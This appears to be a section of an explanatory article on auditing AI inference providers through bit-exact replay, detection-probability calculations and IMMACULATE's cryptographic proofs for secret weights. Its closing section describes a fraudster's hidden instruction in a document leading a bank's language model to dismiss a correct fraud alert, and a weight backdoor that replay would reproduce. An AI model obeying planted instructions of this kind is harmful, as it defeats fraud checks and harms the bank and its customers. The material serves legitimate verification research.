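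The provider has to record the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between GPUs, and the batch size for each step of the calculation. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference in the tests. To check the choice of words, the auditor also needs the seed and the sampling settings.

The auditor doesn't need the same GPU as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from the attention stage of a small language model. Where replay works this well, the auditor doesn't have to allow for rounding differences, so any mismatch means the provider's account of the calculation is wrong.

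Some software remains unpredictable because it adds numbers in whatever order they become ready. Cankaya found this problem in a few programs for compressed models, including the one that ran Kimi K2 Thinking. The imitation program covers only Nvidia hardware and models that use all their weights for each token, though Cankaya expects the approach to extend to other hardware and models.

Providers could avoid recording batch sizes by using software that gives the same result for every batch size. Cankaya puts the slowdown at about 20% for an earlier version of such software, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown for its own. With such software, an auditor could not learn the batch size from the output, which could matter if an agreement limited how much computing a country did.

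An exact test makes partial substitution much easier to detect, because the auditor only has to find one substituted answer. If 10% of answers are substituted, 29 random checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If 0.1% are substituted, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. A large service needs no more checks than a small one with the same share of substituted answers.

### Proofs for secret models

An outside auditor can't use replay if the provider keeps the weights secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider instead prove it did the calculation correctly.

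The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. While answering requests, it also commits to the model's scores at each token choice. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then asks for proofs of the answers. For each answer, the provider proves how far the recorded scores are from those the committed model would have produced in full precision. Ordinary rounding should cause small differences, while substitution or heavy compression should cause larger ones.

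The provider can produce the proofs with secure hardware or use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret numbers. Zero-knowledge proofs are slow. Karvonen and colleagues mention a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. IMMACULATE limits the extra computation by proving only a small sample of answers, and Guo, Qu and colleagues report that it slows the service by about 1% or less.

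They give an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of the false answers, with no false alarms. A 95% chance of catching the provider then takes about 3,000 audited requests:

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

If the provider cheated on 1% of requests, the same calculation would give about 30,000.

IMMACULATE can also address overbilling by providers that charge for hidden reasoning. Customers can't tell from the answer whether a provider has exaggerated the length of this reasoning, but the provider would have to account for the extra tokens in its proof.

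The method assumes a provider that wants to save money or charge more, and that cheats on at least 10% of requests. Someone who wants to change a few important answers, such as a saboteur inside the company, might fit neither assumption. Also, the commitment shows only that the provider used the same model throughout. Unless someone trustworthy has examined the weights, customers can't be sure it is the advertised model.

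| Method | Who needs the weights | What the provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, Rank-Based Uniformity Test and API-TAIL | Auditor | Ordinary answers |
| Token-DiFR | Auditor | Control of the seed and details of the sampling method, except at temperature zero |
| Bit-exact replay | Auditor | Records of the hardware, software and batch sizes; also the seed and sampling settings to check the choice of words |
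| IMMACULATE | Provider | A commitment to the model and proofs for the audited answers |

### An honest calculation on a manipulated input

In Cankaya's notation, all of these methods check that *f*(*x*) = *y*, or that *y* is close enough to what the model *f* would produce from the input *x*. They don't check whether somebody has manipulated *x*.

If a provider secretly adds instructions to a customer's prompt, the auditor has a good chance of noticing, because the trusted copy receives the prompt without them. If an attacker has put the instructions in a document that the customer sends, the copy receives them too, and both models may follow them and give matching answers.

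The same applies to a backdoor in the weights, because an auditor who uses those weights as the trusted copy will reproduce the backdoor's effect.

A fraudster could hide an instruction in a document that causes a bank's language model to dismiss a correct fraud alert. If the provider used the advertised model, the agreed settings and the right seed, a replay would produce the same wrong dismissal, and the provider would pass the audit.
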